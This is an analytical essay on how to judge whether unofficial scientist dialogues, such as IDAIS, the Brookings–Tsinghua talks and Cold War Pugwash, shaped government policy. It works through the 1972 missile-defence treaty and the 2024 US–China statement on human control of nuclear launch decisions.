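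The people who sign a joint statement therefore come closest to meeting all four conditions, partly because those who disagree do not sign. Defining the group by something other than who signed would be more informative. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) shows one way to do this, by mapping who has written papers with whom. It includes only researchers with more than one paper, 4,564 people or about 22% of the authors in its data. Such a map captures working relationships better than citations do, but it cannot show whether co-authors want the same policy, and it leaves out officials, who seldom publish research.

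### Officials who choose their experts

With rival camps available, an official can consult the one whose advice is welcome. Haas acknowledged this. Decision makers sometimes seek advice to legitimise a policy they already want, and if the policy fails they can point to the experts and spread the blame. Critics whom Cross reviews went further:

- David Toke and Ronald Krebs argued that scholars had overstated the influence of these communities and too readily assumed that they had access to decision makers.
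- Krebs also suspected that members might reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests more than their expertise.
- James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop thought that experts end up bargaining like everybody else in politics.

Cross replies that it matters little who brought a group together. The European Commission convenes panels of "wise men", and the United States government first selected the arms control experts Adler studied, yet such groups can develop views of their own. Haas similarly argued that experts whom officials summon for political reasons may push policy in directions the officials never intended.

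Both sides have a point, and an analyst can check what they disagree about. If the minister's speeches favoured red lines for AI before she appointed advisers who favour them, the match between advice and policy is poor evidence that the advisers persuaded her. A policy that contradicted her earlier speeches and moved closer to the advisers' published views would be much better evidence.

### A shock that moves both

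Outside events can also influence the scientists and the government at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British government announced its AI summit in June. The IDAIS scientists first met in October, and the summit opened two weeks later.

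The November summit was announced in June, before the scientists met in October, so their meeting did not prompt it. The scientists could still have affected the summit's statements. ChatGPT and the letters more likely prompted both meetings.

The letters are a complicated case because Bengio and Russell signed both and then helped convene IDAIS. Haas noted that experts sometimes create the shock themselves, with findings that alarm the public and officials together. If the letters did that in 2023, the scientists had influence through a public appeal, not through the private meetings.

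Broader claims of influence have the same weakness. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) lists the growing number of national AI safety institutes and the regular AI summits among the successes of the AI safety community. The community may well have helped, but governments founded the institutes in the years after ChatGPT's release, when they would have wanted some institution to deal with AI even without an organised safety community.

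A numerical example shows how large the illusion can be. Divide time into half-years, and suppose that a capability shock, such as the release of a startling new model, occurs in half of them. In a half-year with a shock, a dialogue issues a statement 80% of the time and the government issues an official text 60% of the time. Without a shock the figures are 20% and 10%. The dialogue and the government each respond to the shock and take no notice of each other. Over 100 half-years the expected counts are:

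| Half-years | Number | With an official text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, dialogue statement | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Shock, no statement | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| No shock, dialogue statement | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| No shock, no statement | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| All with a statement | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All without a statement | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The statements have no effect on whether the government acts, but an organiser who kept a scorecard would find that it acted in 50% of the periods with a statement and in 20% of those without. The gap arises because statements come mostly in periods with a shock, when the government is likely to act anyway. Among shock periods alone, the government acts equally often with or without a statement, and the same is true among quiet periods.

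The order of events would probably also make it look as if the dialogue had influenced the policy. A few scientists can agree on a text in a weekend, but a ministry needs months to clear one, so after a shared shock the dialogue's statement will usually come out first.

Comparing shock periods with each other, and quiet periods with each other, removes the false effect only if the analyst can tell which periods had a shock. Suppose she correctly classifies 80% of shock periods and 80% of quiet ones. Among the periods she labels as shocks, the government acts in 57% of those with a statement and 35% of those without. The false effect has shrunk from 30 points to 22, but it remains because some of those periods were actually quiet, and statements and policies are both rare in quiet periods. People disagree about which model releases startled officials, so 80% accuracy may be optimistic.

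The scorecard can also exaggerate a real effect. If a statement did raise the chance of an official text by 10 points in every period, the scorecard would show 60% with a statement and 20% without. The organiser would then claim 40 points of influence, although the statement added only 10.

### The same people writing both texts

Sometimes a dialogue statement resembles official advice because the same person worked on both. The obvious case is Bengio, who has roles in both IDAIS and the International AI Safety Report. If he believes governments should prepare for systems nobody can shut down, that belief may appear in both the IDAIS statements and the report, and the report might read the same even if IDAIS had never met.

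In a small field, officials can easily mistake one group's view for several independent ones. Ahmed and colleagues expect the AI safety community to keep its voice in the global debate because its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. An official who hears the same warning from a laboratory, a professor and a think tank may therefore count three sources when all three belong to one circle of colleagues.

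The dialogue might still have changed the shared author's views. To show this, an analyst would look for a point that another participant, perhaps a Chinese one, made first. The point would have to be missing from the author's earlier papers and appear in his advice to governments after the meeting.

### Inviting people who already have influence

Organisers want participants whom governments listen to. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors, makes this a criterion for funding in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. It argues that conveners and participants need to reach key decision makers through briefings, written reports or personal connections. Founders Pledge has made or advised on grants to several dialogues, including $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue.

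Inviting well-connected experts is sensible for anyone who wants a dialogue to influence policy, but it makes the dialogue's effect harder to measure. Suppose that in any year officials take up an idea from 30% of well-connected experts and 3% of ordinary researchers. A dialogue that invites only well-connected experts could then report that its participants are ten times as influential as their colleagues, even if the meetings had no effect. It would be fairer to compare participants with experts who were invited but could not come. Founders Pledge says its document describes ways in which dialogues can work, but does not make a definitive case that they do.

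Academic studies can make the same mistake. Haas suggested looking for the members of an epistemic community among experts whose names recur on delegation lists, or who brief diplomats and draft background reports. People chosen this way already have access to government, so finding that the community has access tells us little.

### Governments speaking through the delegates

Founders Pledge reports, from interviews with organisers and participants, that Chinese delegates often read prepared statements that follow the Party line in official sessions and may speak more candidly elsewhere. Each side tends to expect the other to brief its officials afterwards. An official who took part in US–China talks on AI and biology told the news site DefenseScoop that somebody was surely collecting information on the delegation at every meeting. The official welcomed this because the Americans wanted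 to share information.

A government can use a dialogue to float a position that it is not ready to announce. Founders Pledge cites a Reuters report on nuclear talks run by the American think tank Pacific Forum, in which Chinese delegates offered reassurances that China would not resort to nuclear threats over Taiwan. If Beijing made the same commitment officially a year later, the simpler explanation would be that the delegates had described an existing policy or one that Beijing was already considering, even though the talks came first.

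A government that decides which of its citizens may attend can send people who already agree with it and later appear to adopt what they said.

A dialogue may still have some influence when a government uses it to float a position. Beijing might try out a sentence through its delegates, learn that the Americans would accept it, and only then offer it in official talks. The idea would be Beijing's, but an organiser could fairly claim that the dialogue gave Beijing a reason to go ahead.

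### Evidence that separates the explanations

Haas recommended comparing countries where an expert community had been active with countries where it had not, and comparing policy before and after its activity. The same approach works for dialogues, where researchers can also look at issues that a dialogue skipped and ideas that only one meeting produced. The expected results differ depending on whether the dialogue influenced policy or something else changed both.

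| Explanation | Issues the dialogue skipped | Countries that took no part | An idea peculiar to one meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dialogue had an effect | Policy changes less | Policy changes less, unless officials there read the statement | Enters official texts after the meeting |
| Common cause | Policy changes as much | Policy changes as much | Stays out of official texts |
| Same people wrote both | Policy changes wherever their other advice went | Policy changes if they advise those governments too | Appears in their earlier writing |
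| Selection | Policy changes less if organisers picked promising issues | Policy changes less if organisers picked willing countries | Stays out of official texts |
| Government used the delegates | Policy changes less | Policy changes less | Appears in the government's own earlier files |

Looking at issues a dialogue skipped and countries that did not take part can help reveal a common cause. If governments acted on deepfakes, which a dialogue had discussed, and just as quickly on AI in hiring, which it had not, a shock that affected both issues would be enough to explain the action. If they acted only on deepfakes, the dialogue is more likely to have had an influence, but organisers tend to choose issues on which agreement is already near, so governments might have acted anyway. The most useful comparison would be with issues cut from a draft agenda only for lack of time, because those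 were not dropped as hopeless, though only the organisers would have that draft.

Comparisons between countries have a similar flaw. The United States and China differ from countries outside the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in many ways that affect policy on military AI, including the size of their arsenals. The problem is worse for IDAIS because its statements are public, so they could also influence countries that took no part in the dialogue.

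Unusual shared ideas are the best evidence of influence, for the same reason that unusual shared wording is. A shock can draw everyone's attention to a subject, but it rarely leads two groups that have not been in touch to the same unusual combination of proposals. Cross retells a trade case from Haas's special issue, in which William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis argued that experts had persuaded governments to bring services such as banking into the world trade rules. Governments did not initially even talk about services as trade, so they were less likely to have arrived at the idea unaided. AI dialogues seldom offer such clear evidence, because most of what they propose, such as testing models before release or keeping humans in control of weapons, had circulated for years before the scientists met.

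## What the Pugwash record shows about the 1972 missile-defence treaty

Nuclear scientists held dialogues like these long before AI researchers did. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met at the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton's estate in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which still run, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with their co-founder, the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Their best-documented claim to have changed policy concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Scholars have had decades to test this claim and have seen some of the Soviet archives, so the case shows how much evidence we can expect to find for a claim of this kind.

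The treaty restricted systems that shoot down incoming missiles. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories, but allowed each two sites, one around its capital and one around a launch area for long-range missiles. In 1974 they agreed to reduce this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The claim for Pugwash's influence on the treaty is that American scientists concluded that missile defences were dangerous and persuaded Soviet colleagues of this, at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it. On this account, the Soviet scientists took the argument to their leaders, who accepted limits they would otherwise have refused. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, made the claim in a strong form, writing that the Americans had achieved "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position".

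*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the Cornell political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the fullest case that Pugwash influenced the treaty. Evangelista worked in Russian archives, interviewed Russian and Western activists and policymakers, and concluded that networks like Pugwash had at times been crucial to Soviet policy. A 2022 re-examination of his evidence, written for philanthropists who might fund unofficial talks, found his account of the scientists convincing but expressed much less confidence that they had been decisive.

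### An argument against defending oneself

The American argument sounds odd at first, because it holds that a country can endanger itself by building a shield. It has two parts.

Missile defence could drive an arms race. If a defence could stop half of 1,000 incoming warheads, the attacker could restore its threat by building 1,000 more. The extra warheads would probably cost less than the defence, and both sides would end up poorer and no safer.

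The other part of the argument is that missile defences could make a crisis more dangerous. If each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 300, the defence is of little use against a full attack. But a side that strikes first might destroy 800 of its enemy's warheads on the ground, and its defence could then stop the remaining 200. If both governments know this, each has a reason to fire first.

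The argument that defences are bad is unusual enough to trace, since few officials would reach it on their own. In the 1960s the Soviet military still wanted to be able to strike first if it thought an American attack was coming, which left little room for the worry about crises. Even the Soviet scientists at Pugwash did not at first accept the logic of deterrence behind the argument, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of newer work on Pugwash. Their American counterparts worked hard to persuade them. The argument that later appeared in Moscow had therefore very likely come from America, though not necessarily through Pugwash.

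The Americans had also developed the idea at home. They used Pugwash to present it, and the record contains no evidence that the two sides came up with it together.

### The head of the Soviet delegation

There is good evidence that somebody changed his mind, though most of it concerns one man, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who headed the Soviet Pugwash group. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, he argued that the Soviet Union should have missile defences. A booklet by British Pugwash (2025), the network's British arm, reports that he later recorded having privately come to oppose them at a Pugwash meeting that same year. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change also thought that conversations with Americans had changed his view. He first opposed missile defences in public at the Sochi conference in 1969.

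Claims of influence usually lack before-and-after evidence like this. Someone heard Millionshchikov defend the old view, and people on both sides described the new one. The evidence has three weaknesses.

- His speech in Udaipur may not have been his own opinion. Moscow watched its delegates and expected them to support its policy, so in January he may have been reciting a position, and later in the year he may have been speaking more freely.
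- The accounts disagree about when and where it happened. British Pugwash places the change at a Pugwash meeting in 1964, while the American witnesses emphasise informal meetings outside the conferences. In the 1980s a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists recalling that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. The letter may describe other people, or simply a slower process.
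- He waited five years to say it in public, by which time his government's position was moving too.

British Pugwash adds that official talks on strategic arms began in Helsinki a month after the Sochi meeting. This timing is poor evidence that the meeting influenced the talks, since two rival governments could hardly have arranged them in a month. More likely, Millionshchikov felt able to speak because Moscow was about to negotiate.

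It is harder to say whether he would have changed his mind without Pugwash. Soviet scientists could read American journals, and some Soviet citizens who never went to Pugwash came to oppose missile defences, partly through their own reflection. Evangelista thinks these people were unusually independent-minded. But the journals discussed the subject from the American side, whereas a visiting American could explain to a Soviet physicist why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, and could try again next time if the first attempt failed. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other place to talk about nuclear policy, so it is plausible that Pugwash mattered.

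The Pugwash record has to include the groups that grew out of the conferences. The conferences themselves became large, with 175 delegates in London in 1962, and Kubbig argues that scientists needed smaller gatherings to have any effect on policy. Kubbig traces one of these, a US–Soviet study group on arms control, to a proposal at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 until 1975. If the persuading happened in Doty's group, the large conferences helped mainly by introducing people to each other.

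At the 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences, and a Soviet military official argued against them. The disagreement attracted the attention of the political leadership. It seems to have been real, because a delegation reciting an agreed line would not have split in front of foreigners.

### From the scientists to the leaders

The small circle that decided to sign the treaty included the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister and the members of a commission on arms control. Pugwash scientists had several ways of reaching them. Some knew leaders or commission members personally, and some had superiors in the Academy of Sciences whom the leaders respected. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group in December 1967. One regular at Pugwash worked for the KGB and could have reported directly to the leadership.

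All of this shows that scientists had the opportunity to argue against missile defences, but there is very little direct evidence that any of them did. The closest evidence is that the president of the Academy of Sciences, who would have talked about arms control with the Pugwash scientists, argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important meeting, but that meeting was about offensive forces.

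Evangelista looked for more in the files of the Academy, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. According to notes of a March 1994 conversation with him, published on the website Russian Peace and Democracy, the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. This gap counts only a little against the claim, because Soviet officials did much of their business in secret and, as Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) point out in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, governments still classify many of the relevant records.

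In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, the slides for a talk in Trieste, Evangelista (2023) quotes a report on 15 years of Pugwash that he found in Millionshchikov's papers. The report is dated 24 September 1972 and addressed to the Academy's governing body. He calls it particularly valuable. It comes from inside the Soviet system, dates from the year of the treaty, and was not for foreign readers. The report says governments had taken up several Pugwash proposals and used them in drafting treaties, and it lists the missile-defence treaty among the results.

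Evangelista also says that Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support, which gave him good reason to mention the most famous treaty of the year. His list also names the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the test ban, the seabed treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the first agreement on strategic offensive arms. Because the list covers most of the arms agreements of the previous decade, it is weak evidence about any one of them.

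As in the earlier arithmetic, suppose the report would list the treaty with probability 0.95 if Pugwash had influenced it and 0.70 if it had not. An analyst who began at 50% would then move to about 58%. The second figure is less certain because the readers were Soviet officials, some of whom may have known where the policy came from and could have caught an obvious falsehood. An analyst who thinks that risk would have deterred Millionshchikov would lower the 0.70, perhaps to 0.40, and end at about 70%.

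The report is better evidence of how Pugwash discussions reached governments. Millionshchikov wrote that Pugwash mattered because its participants understood the problems and could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible for them. His superiors evidently expected delegates to report back, and the delegates would have done so whether or not they agreed with the Americans.

The Soviet government also came to justify limits on missile defences, in public and in private talks with the Americans, with the strategic argument that American scientists had been making. Evangelista takes this as a sign that people who held that view had made Soviet leaders familiar with it. Someone certainly had, but Soviet officials could have learned the argument from the American negotiators themselves, and a negotiator who wants a deal may well adopt the other side's reasoning to show willingness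 to agree.

### Other reasons to sign

Three rival explanations do not need the scientists at all, and the available evidence fits each of them fairly well.

Soviet leaders may have doubted that missile defences would work, in which case they would have given up little by agreeing to limit them. Soviet projects had run into failures, and some internal assessments had found the technology unviable.

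Brezhnev and his prime minister also wanted some success in arms control. Evangelista's slides list other pressures that made Moscow receptive, including rough parity with the United States, the cost of the arms race and the memory of the Second World War.

The United States government had adopted the argument, and its officials also made it to Soviet leaders before and during the official talks. Soviet leaders would therefore have heard it even if no Soviet scientist had ever been to Pugwash.

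These explanations can also work together. Leaders who doubted the technology and wanted a treaty could have used the strategic argument as a respectable reason for doing what already suited them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for wanting arms control (to disarm, to make war less likely by stabilising the balance, and to gain an advantage) and argues that this treaty served all three. Because people could support the same text for different reasons, its strategic wording does not settle what Brezhnev thought.

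Most of the disagreement is about how confident Soviet leaders still were in missile defence around 1970. Evangelista believes that a good deal of misplaced optimism remained. If so, the leaders were giving up something they valued, and a general wish for an agreement seems too weak a reason for that, so the scientists' argument becomes important. If the technical advisers were all pessimistic, the leaders would probably have accepted limits without the scientists' argument. The 2022 re-examination concluded that the two possibilities were about equally likely.

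On that judgement, if the scientists could have been decisive only in the optimistic case, the chance that they were decisive is at most 50%, and the other steps lower it further. If there is a 70% chance that the argument reached the leaders through scientists and carried weight, and a 60% chance that the American officials would not have made it persuasive by themselves, the result is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 21%. The 70% and 60% figures are illustrative, but even at 90% each the result is only about 41%.

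It is much more plausible that the scientists contributed to the treaty than that they were decisive. They may have made the idea of limiting missile defences familiar, so that leaders recognised it when American officials raised it, or they may have given a hesitant commission member an argument to use against the military. Nobody has the records that would show whether either happened.

The re-examination graded six claims that supporters make for unofficial talks, using this case alone.

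| Claim | Evidence from the treaty case |
|---|---|
| Participants come up with new policy ideas | None in favour |
| Participants change their policy preferences | Strong |
| Those changes would not have happened otherwise | Weak, in favour |
| Participants carry ideas to governments and change policy | Weak, in favour |
| Talks share information and build relationships | None for information; strong for relationships |
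| Participants advance solutions that both sides can accept | Weak, in favour |

The grades fall as the claims move from the meeting room to the government, where there are also fewer documents. People chose this case because it looked like a triumph, so the grades for an ordinary dialogue would probably be lower.

It is also unclear how much the treaty changed what the two militaries did. By 1972 neither country was about to build a shield against a full-scale attack, and the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing quickly afterwards. The treaty did improve relations, and it gave both governments a shared vocabulary for discussing deterrence, which probably made later negotiations easier. If the Pugwash scientists influenced the treaty, they most likely did so by contributing to that vocabulary.

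### How the American idea spread

Adler offers the best-known explanation of where the treaty's ideas came from. In his account, an American expert community worked out the theory of arms control at home, and the American government selected that community's ideas as the basis for negotiation. The ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the 1972 treaty put them into practice. The most important community was therefore a national one, and Soviet scientists received its ideas later.

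The American half of this is well supported. Around 1960, scientists and strategists at Harvard and MIT held a joint seminar on arms control. Evangelista's slides list Thomas Schelling, Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner among its members. Kissinger was US national security adviser when the treaty was signed. James Cameron, a historian of American missile defence, notes that the 1972 agreements matched Schelling's view that arms control should aim at stability between the superpowers. The idea could therefore have reached the White House without the help of a Soviet delegate.

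Adler's account supports the claim about Pugwash in that it explains why the two governments ended up with the same unusual argument and makes independent invention in Moscow unlikely. But it also weakens the claim, because once Washington had taken up the idea, diplomats as well as scientists could have carried it to Moscow. The same people sometimes used both routes. According to Evangelista and colleagues, members of the American Pugwash delegation at times kept in close touch with the White House, partly so that their foreign colleagues would take them seriously. The State Department sometimes tried to restrict them, and in the early 1960s it forbade advisers to the government's disarmament agency from holding separate meetings with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices. A Soviet physicist could reasonably wonder whether a delegate with White House contacts was expressing his own view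 or his government's.

Some accounts credit Pugwash with less than Evangelista and Kubbig do, though fewer than one might expect.

Kraft, Nehring and Sachse write that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly, but that its informal way of working makes its achievements hard to assess. They doubt that Pugwash was an epistemic community in Haas's sense, whereas Kubbig thought it was.

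David Holloway, a political scientist who studies Soviet nuclear policy, mainly offers a rival explanation for Soviet acceptance of the treaty, not a judgement of Pugwash's influence. He describes a shift in Soviet strategy during the 1960s, from striking first in a crisis to deterring an attack by being able to retaliate. Leaders who had made that shift would find limits on defences easier to accept. Pugwash scientists may have helped bring the shift about, but there are several other explanations for it, and much of the pressure came from the military. If Holloway is right, the scientists were arguing with a government that was already moving towards their position.

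The historian Paul Rubinson is not a sceptic about Pugwash's influence, though he warns in *Pugwash literature review* (2019) that the privacy of the meetings and the complexity of the organisation make research difficult. Karnofsky (2019), an officer of the foundation that supported the work, reports in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* that Rubinson's review quotes people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties who credited Pugwash directly. Their testimony is better evidence than an organiser's, but they had friends at Pugwash, and a negotiator can know that scientists helped him without knowing what persuaded Brezhnev. Karnofsky also says that he had not reviewed a highly detailed case for Pugwash's impact.

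Outright scepticism about Pugwash's impact is mostly brief. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* mentions the organisation's "modest impact on world politics" in passing, and also credits it with significant achievements during the Cold War.

Evidence about other nuclear decisions is better in some ways and worse in others. For the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, Physics Today's review of *Unarmed Forces* praises the extraordinary detail in which Evangelista follows the thinking of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. But the idea that British Pugwash traces to a 1962 meeting was to detect underground explosions from their tremors, using sealed boxes of instruments, and this had little use in a treaty that allowed underground tests. For the 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests for a time, there is testimony from the leader himself. Gorbachev told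 Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. No one has comparable testimony from Brezhnev, although Rotblat was especially likely to welcome Gorbachev's remark, which was about his general outlook more than the halt in testing.

### Nuclear sources and AI sources

To assess a claim about the AI dialogues, such as the one about the Lima statement, an analyst today has more public text than the early students of Pugwash had, but almost nothing from inside governments.

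| Kind of source | The 1972 treaty | AI dialogues in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published statements | Conference statements and proceedings, which Pugwash sent to heads of state | Signed IDAIS statements; the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary and reports |
| Organisers' own papers | Rotblat's collection at Churchill College, Cambridge | Still with the organisers |
| Participants' views before and after | Speeches, later recollections and a few witnesses | Many papers, talks and interviews, usually dated |
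| Delegates' reports to their governments | Millionshchikov's 1972 report; little else | None public |
| Government files | Partly open in Moscow since the 1990s; many still classified | Closed |
| Memoirs and interviews | Scientists and negotiators, often decades later | Organisers, within months of the event |
| Testimony from a leader | None from Brezhnev; Gorbachev on the 1980s | None known |

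People interviewed within months of the events remember more and have had less time to agree on a story. But those who talk early are mostly organisers, who are still raising money and inviting guests, while officials who might contradict them are still in office or bound by secrecy. In the nuclear case, the negotiators eventually spoke, and their testimony is among the strongest evidence there is.

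The archives may take a long time to open. Evangelista had worked in the Soviet files by early 1994, 22 years after the treaty was signed and only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The American and Chinese governments are unlikely to voluntarily open their files on AI and nuclear weapons by 2046, 22 years after the Lima statement. When scholars do see those files, they may find as little about conversations between scientists and leaders as Evangelista did.

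AI researchers publish constantly and often say in public what they think governments should do. Soviet physicists rarely left this kind of evidence. A researcher could check in an afternoon whether Bengio or Yao supported a particular red line before the 2024 Beijing meeting, whereas scholars still disagree about the year Soviet physicists changed their minds.

Evangelista compared the Cold War with the present in his 2023 slides and ended mostly with questions. He asked whether scientists have the privileged access to China's leaders that they had to the Soviet Union's, and whether China's leaders could follow the scientists' advice if the security establishment objected. He also pointed out that unofficial contact between Americans and Soviets was rare, while contact between Americans and Chinese is extensive, so meetings of arms-control scientists are no longer so special. In 1964 a Soviet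 physicist who had changed his mind about missile defence after meeting Americans had probably met them through Pugwash, whereas a Chinese official who holds an American view of AI today could have picked it up from a conference paper, a company, a former student or a newspaper.

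## The US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's influence on the Lima statement is hard to establish, as with Pugwash, because the government files are closed. But the public record has more dates than in Pugwash's case, and they narrow the question to why China changed its position. The United States committed itself in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. China held out through 2023 and most of 2024, then agreed in Lima that November.

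### What the presidents agreed

Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024 during an Asia-Pacific summit. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout, and the agreement consists of matching sentences in the two readouts. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of the Chinese readout, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024) from China's Ministry of Commerce, has the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. In the Chinese-language text by Han and Yang, reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, the clause ends a long sentence on AI governance. Its literal translation is that the two sides "should maintain" human control of the decision. The nuclear clause doesn't mention AI, but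 all three versions place it in a passage about AI.

The American readout also includes commitments to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. The Chinese versions omit both but keep the nuclear clause, so Beijing evidently chose to publish that clause.

Both governments praised their "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI, and neither mentioned unofficial talks. The omission is weak evidence against those talks having influenced the statement, since governments seldom thank scholars in summaries of presidential meetings.

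### Who credits the unofficial talks

Kahl said at the Brookings webinar in January 2025 that agreement on keeping humans in control of launch decisions had "come to light" in the dialogue, according to the transcript. His wording suggests that both teams may have already held this view when they arrived. The timing casts doubt on Forrest's stronger claim, which traces the presidents' agreement to the glossary, because China declined to sign an international text on the same principle in September 2024, the month after the teams published the glossary.

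Meserole was more careful, saying only that there was "some evidence" for the organisers' original theory that norms could start between the two countries and spread. None of the three Chinese panellists claimed credit for Lima. Xiao Qian said political tension had limited the dialogue's progress, and that scholars should prepare the ground while governments might not be ready to talk.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the most direct published claim of influence, crediting five years of discussion in the dialogue with laying the groundwork for the presidents' decision. It cites no meeting, official or document as evidence. It also describes the agreement as a rule that AI should never have the power to start a nuclear war, which is firmer than a stated "need" for human control.

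The Cold War cases still show how little the Lima clause covers. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer, saw a warning of five incoming American missiles, judged it false, and did not recommend retaliation. His job was to inform the decision, which other people would have made. A country could replace him with software and still keep the Lima commitment, as long as a human gave the final order. The article argues for a wider ban that would also cover conventional strikes on an enemy's nuclear weapons.

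Kahl, Forrest and the article all speak for one institution or its funder, so their statements count as roughly one piece of evidence.

### How Beijing's position changed

The public record of the negotiation runs as follows.

- **2022.** In its Nuclear Posture Review, a published statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts. The United States made a similar commitment with France and Britain.
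- **February 2023.** Washington issued a political declaration on military AI for other countries to endorse. It included the nuclear commitment.
- **June 2023.** Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, sought a wider agreement among the nuclear powers.
- **November 2023.** Days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in California, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear warhead control. They made no such pledge. Biden's aides said that Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's senior foreign affairs official. Washington had by then removed the nuclear passage from its own declaration, because other countries wanted more discussion before they endorsed it.
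- **May 2024.** Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American commitment, according to Asia Financial. Later that month the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva.
- **June 2024.** Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council said that Beijing had not accepted the principle in Geneva, The Washington Times (2024) reported. At the same conference Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, thought that AI might be one of the few nuclear subjects China would discuss.
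- **September 2024.** A summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over nuclear weapons. China took part but did not sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), a report from the news agency AFP.
- **November 2024.** Xi agreed in Lima.

The public knows of China's refusal in Geneva only from a newspaper's paraphrase of an American official, and of its refusal in Seoul only because China's signature was missing. The Chinese embassy in Seoul gave AFP no immediate comment. Beijing may have objected to the idea itself, or to the wording, the forum or the country proposing it.

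The wording did change. The texts differ in how much of the process they reserve for humans.

| Text | What humans must control | China's response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | None needed; this was US policy | Lawfare |
| US political declaration, first version, February 2023 | All actions critical to informing and executing a state's decisions | Did not endorse | Lawfare, Breaking Defense |
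| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Did not sign | Fortune |
| Lima, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Agreed | White House |

Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) reported that 45 other countries, but not China, had joined the American declaration.

A rule about all actions might restrict software that analyses radar data or routes orders, but a rule about only the decision to use nuclear weapons does not. China is improving its early warning and rapid response, according to the State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It could therefore have opposed the Seoul sentence and accepted the Lima one without changing its position.

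The shorter wording resembles the common understanding that the Brookings organisers reported in spring 2024, that humans must control the final decision. Their commentary appears to be the dialogue's earliest public statement of the principle. American negotiators could have learned from the scholars which sentence Beijing would accept. But officials already had a short form of their own by June 2024, when Chhabra described the US position as keeping autonomous systems away from any launch decision. Removing "informing and executing" from the American text would also leave only the decision. Washington, Paris and London had all endorsed the broader principle before the dialogue published anything on it, so the wording cannot show that the idea began with the scholars.

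### Persuasion by the scholars

The dialogue could have persuaded Beijing only if Chinese participants accepted the principle and took it to officials, who then changed policy because of it. Schneider said that even her first hypothetical scenarios for the teams included AI and nuclear weapons, and that the participants found they could discuss them. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese side, recalled that almost everyone in the war games kept stressing the need for a human in the loop. Neither described a Chinese participant who initially opposed the principle. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, probably knew people in government who could have passed the idea on, but there is no public evidence that she or anyone else took it to officials.

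There is a good theoretical reason to think scholars could have helped. Lawfare suggested that China's caution in 2023 partly reflected "reactive devaluation", the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. The offer may also have looked worse because the United States had already adopted the policy and would have given up nothing in a joint pledge. An official who distrusts an idea from the White House might be more open to the same idea from Tsinghua. When Lawfare wrote, the two governments seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI, while the scholars had been meeting for four years.

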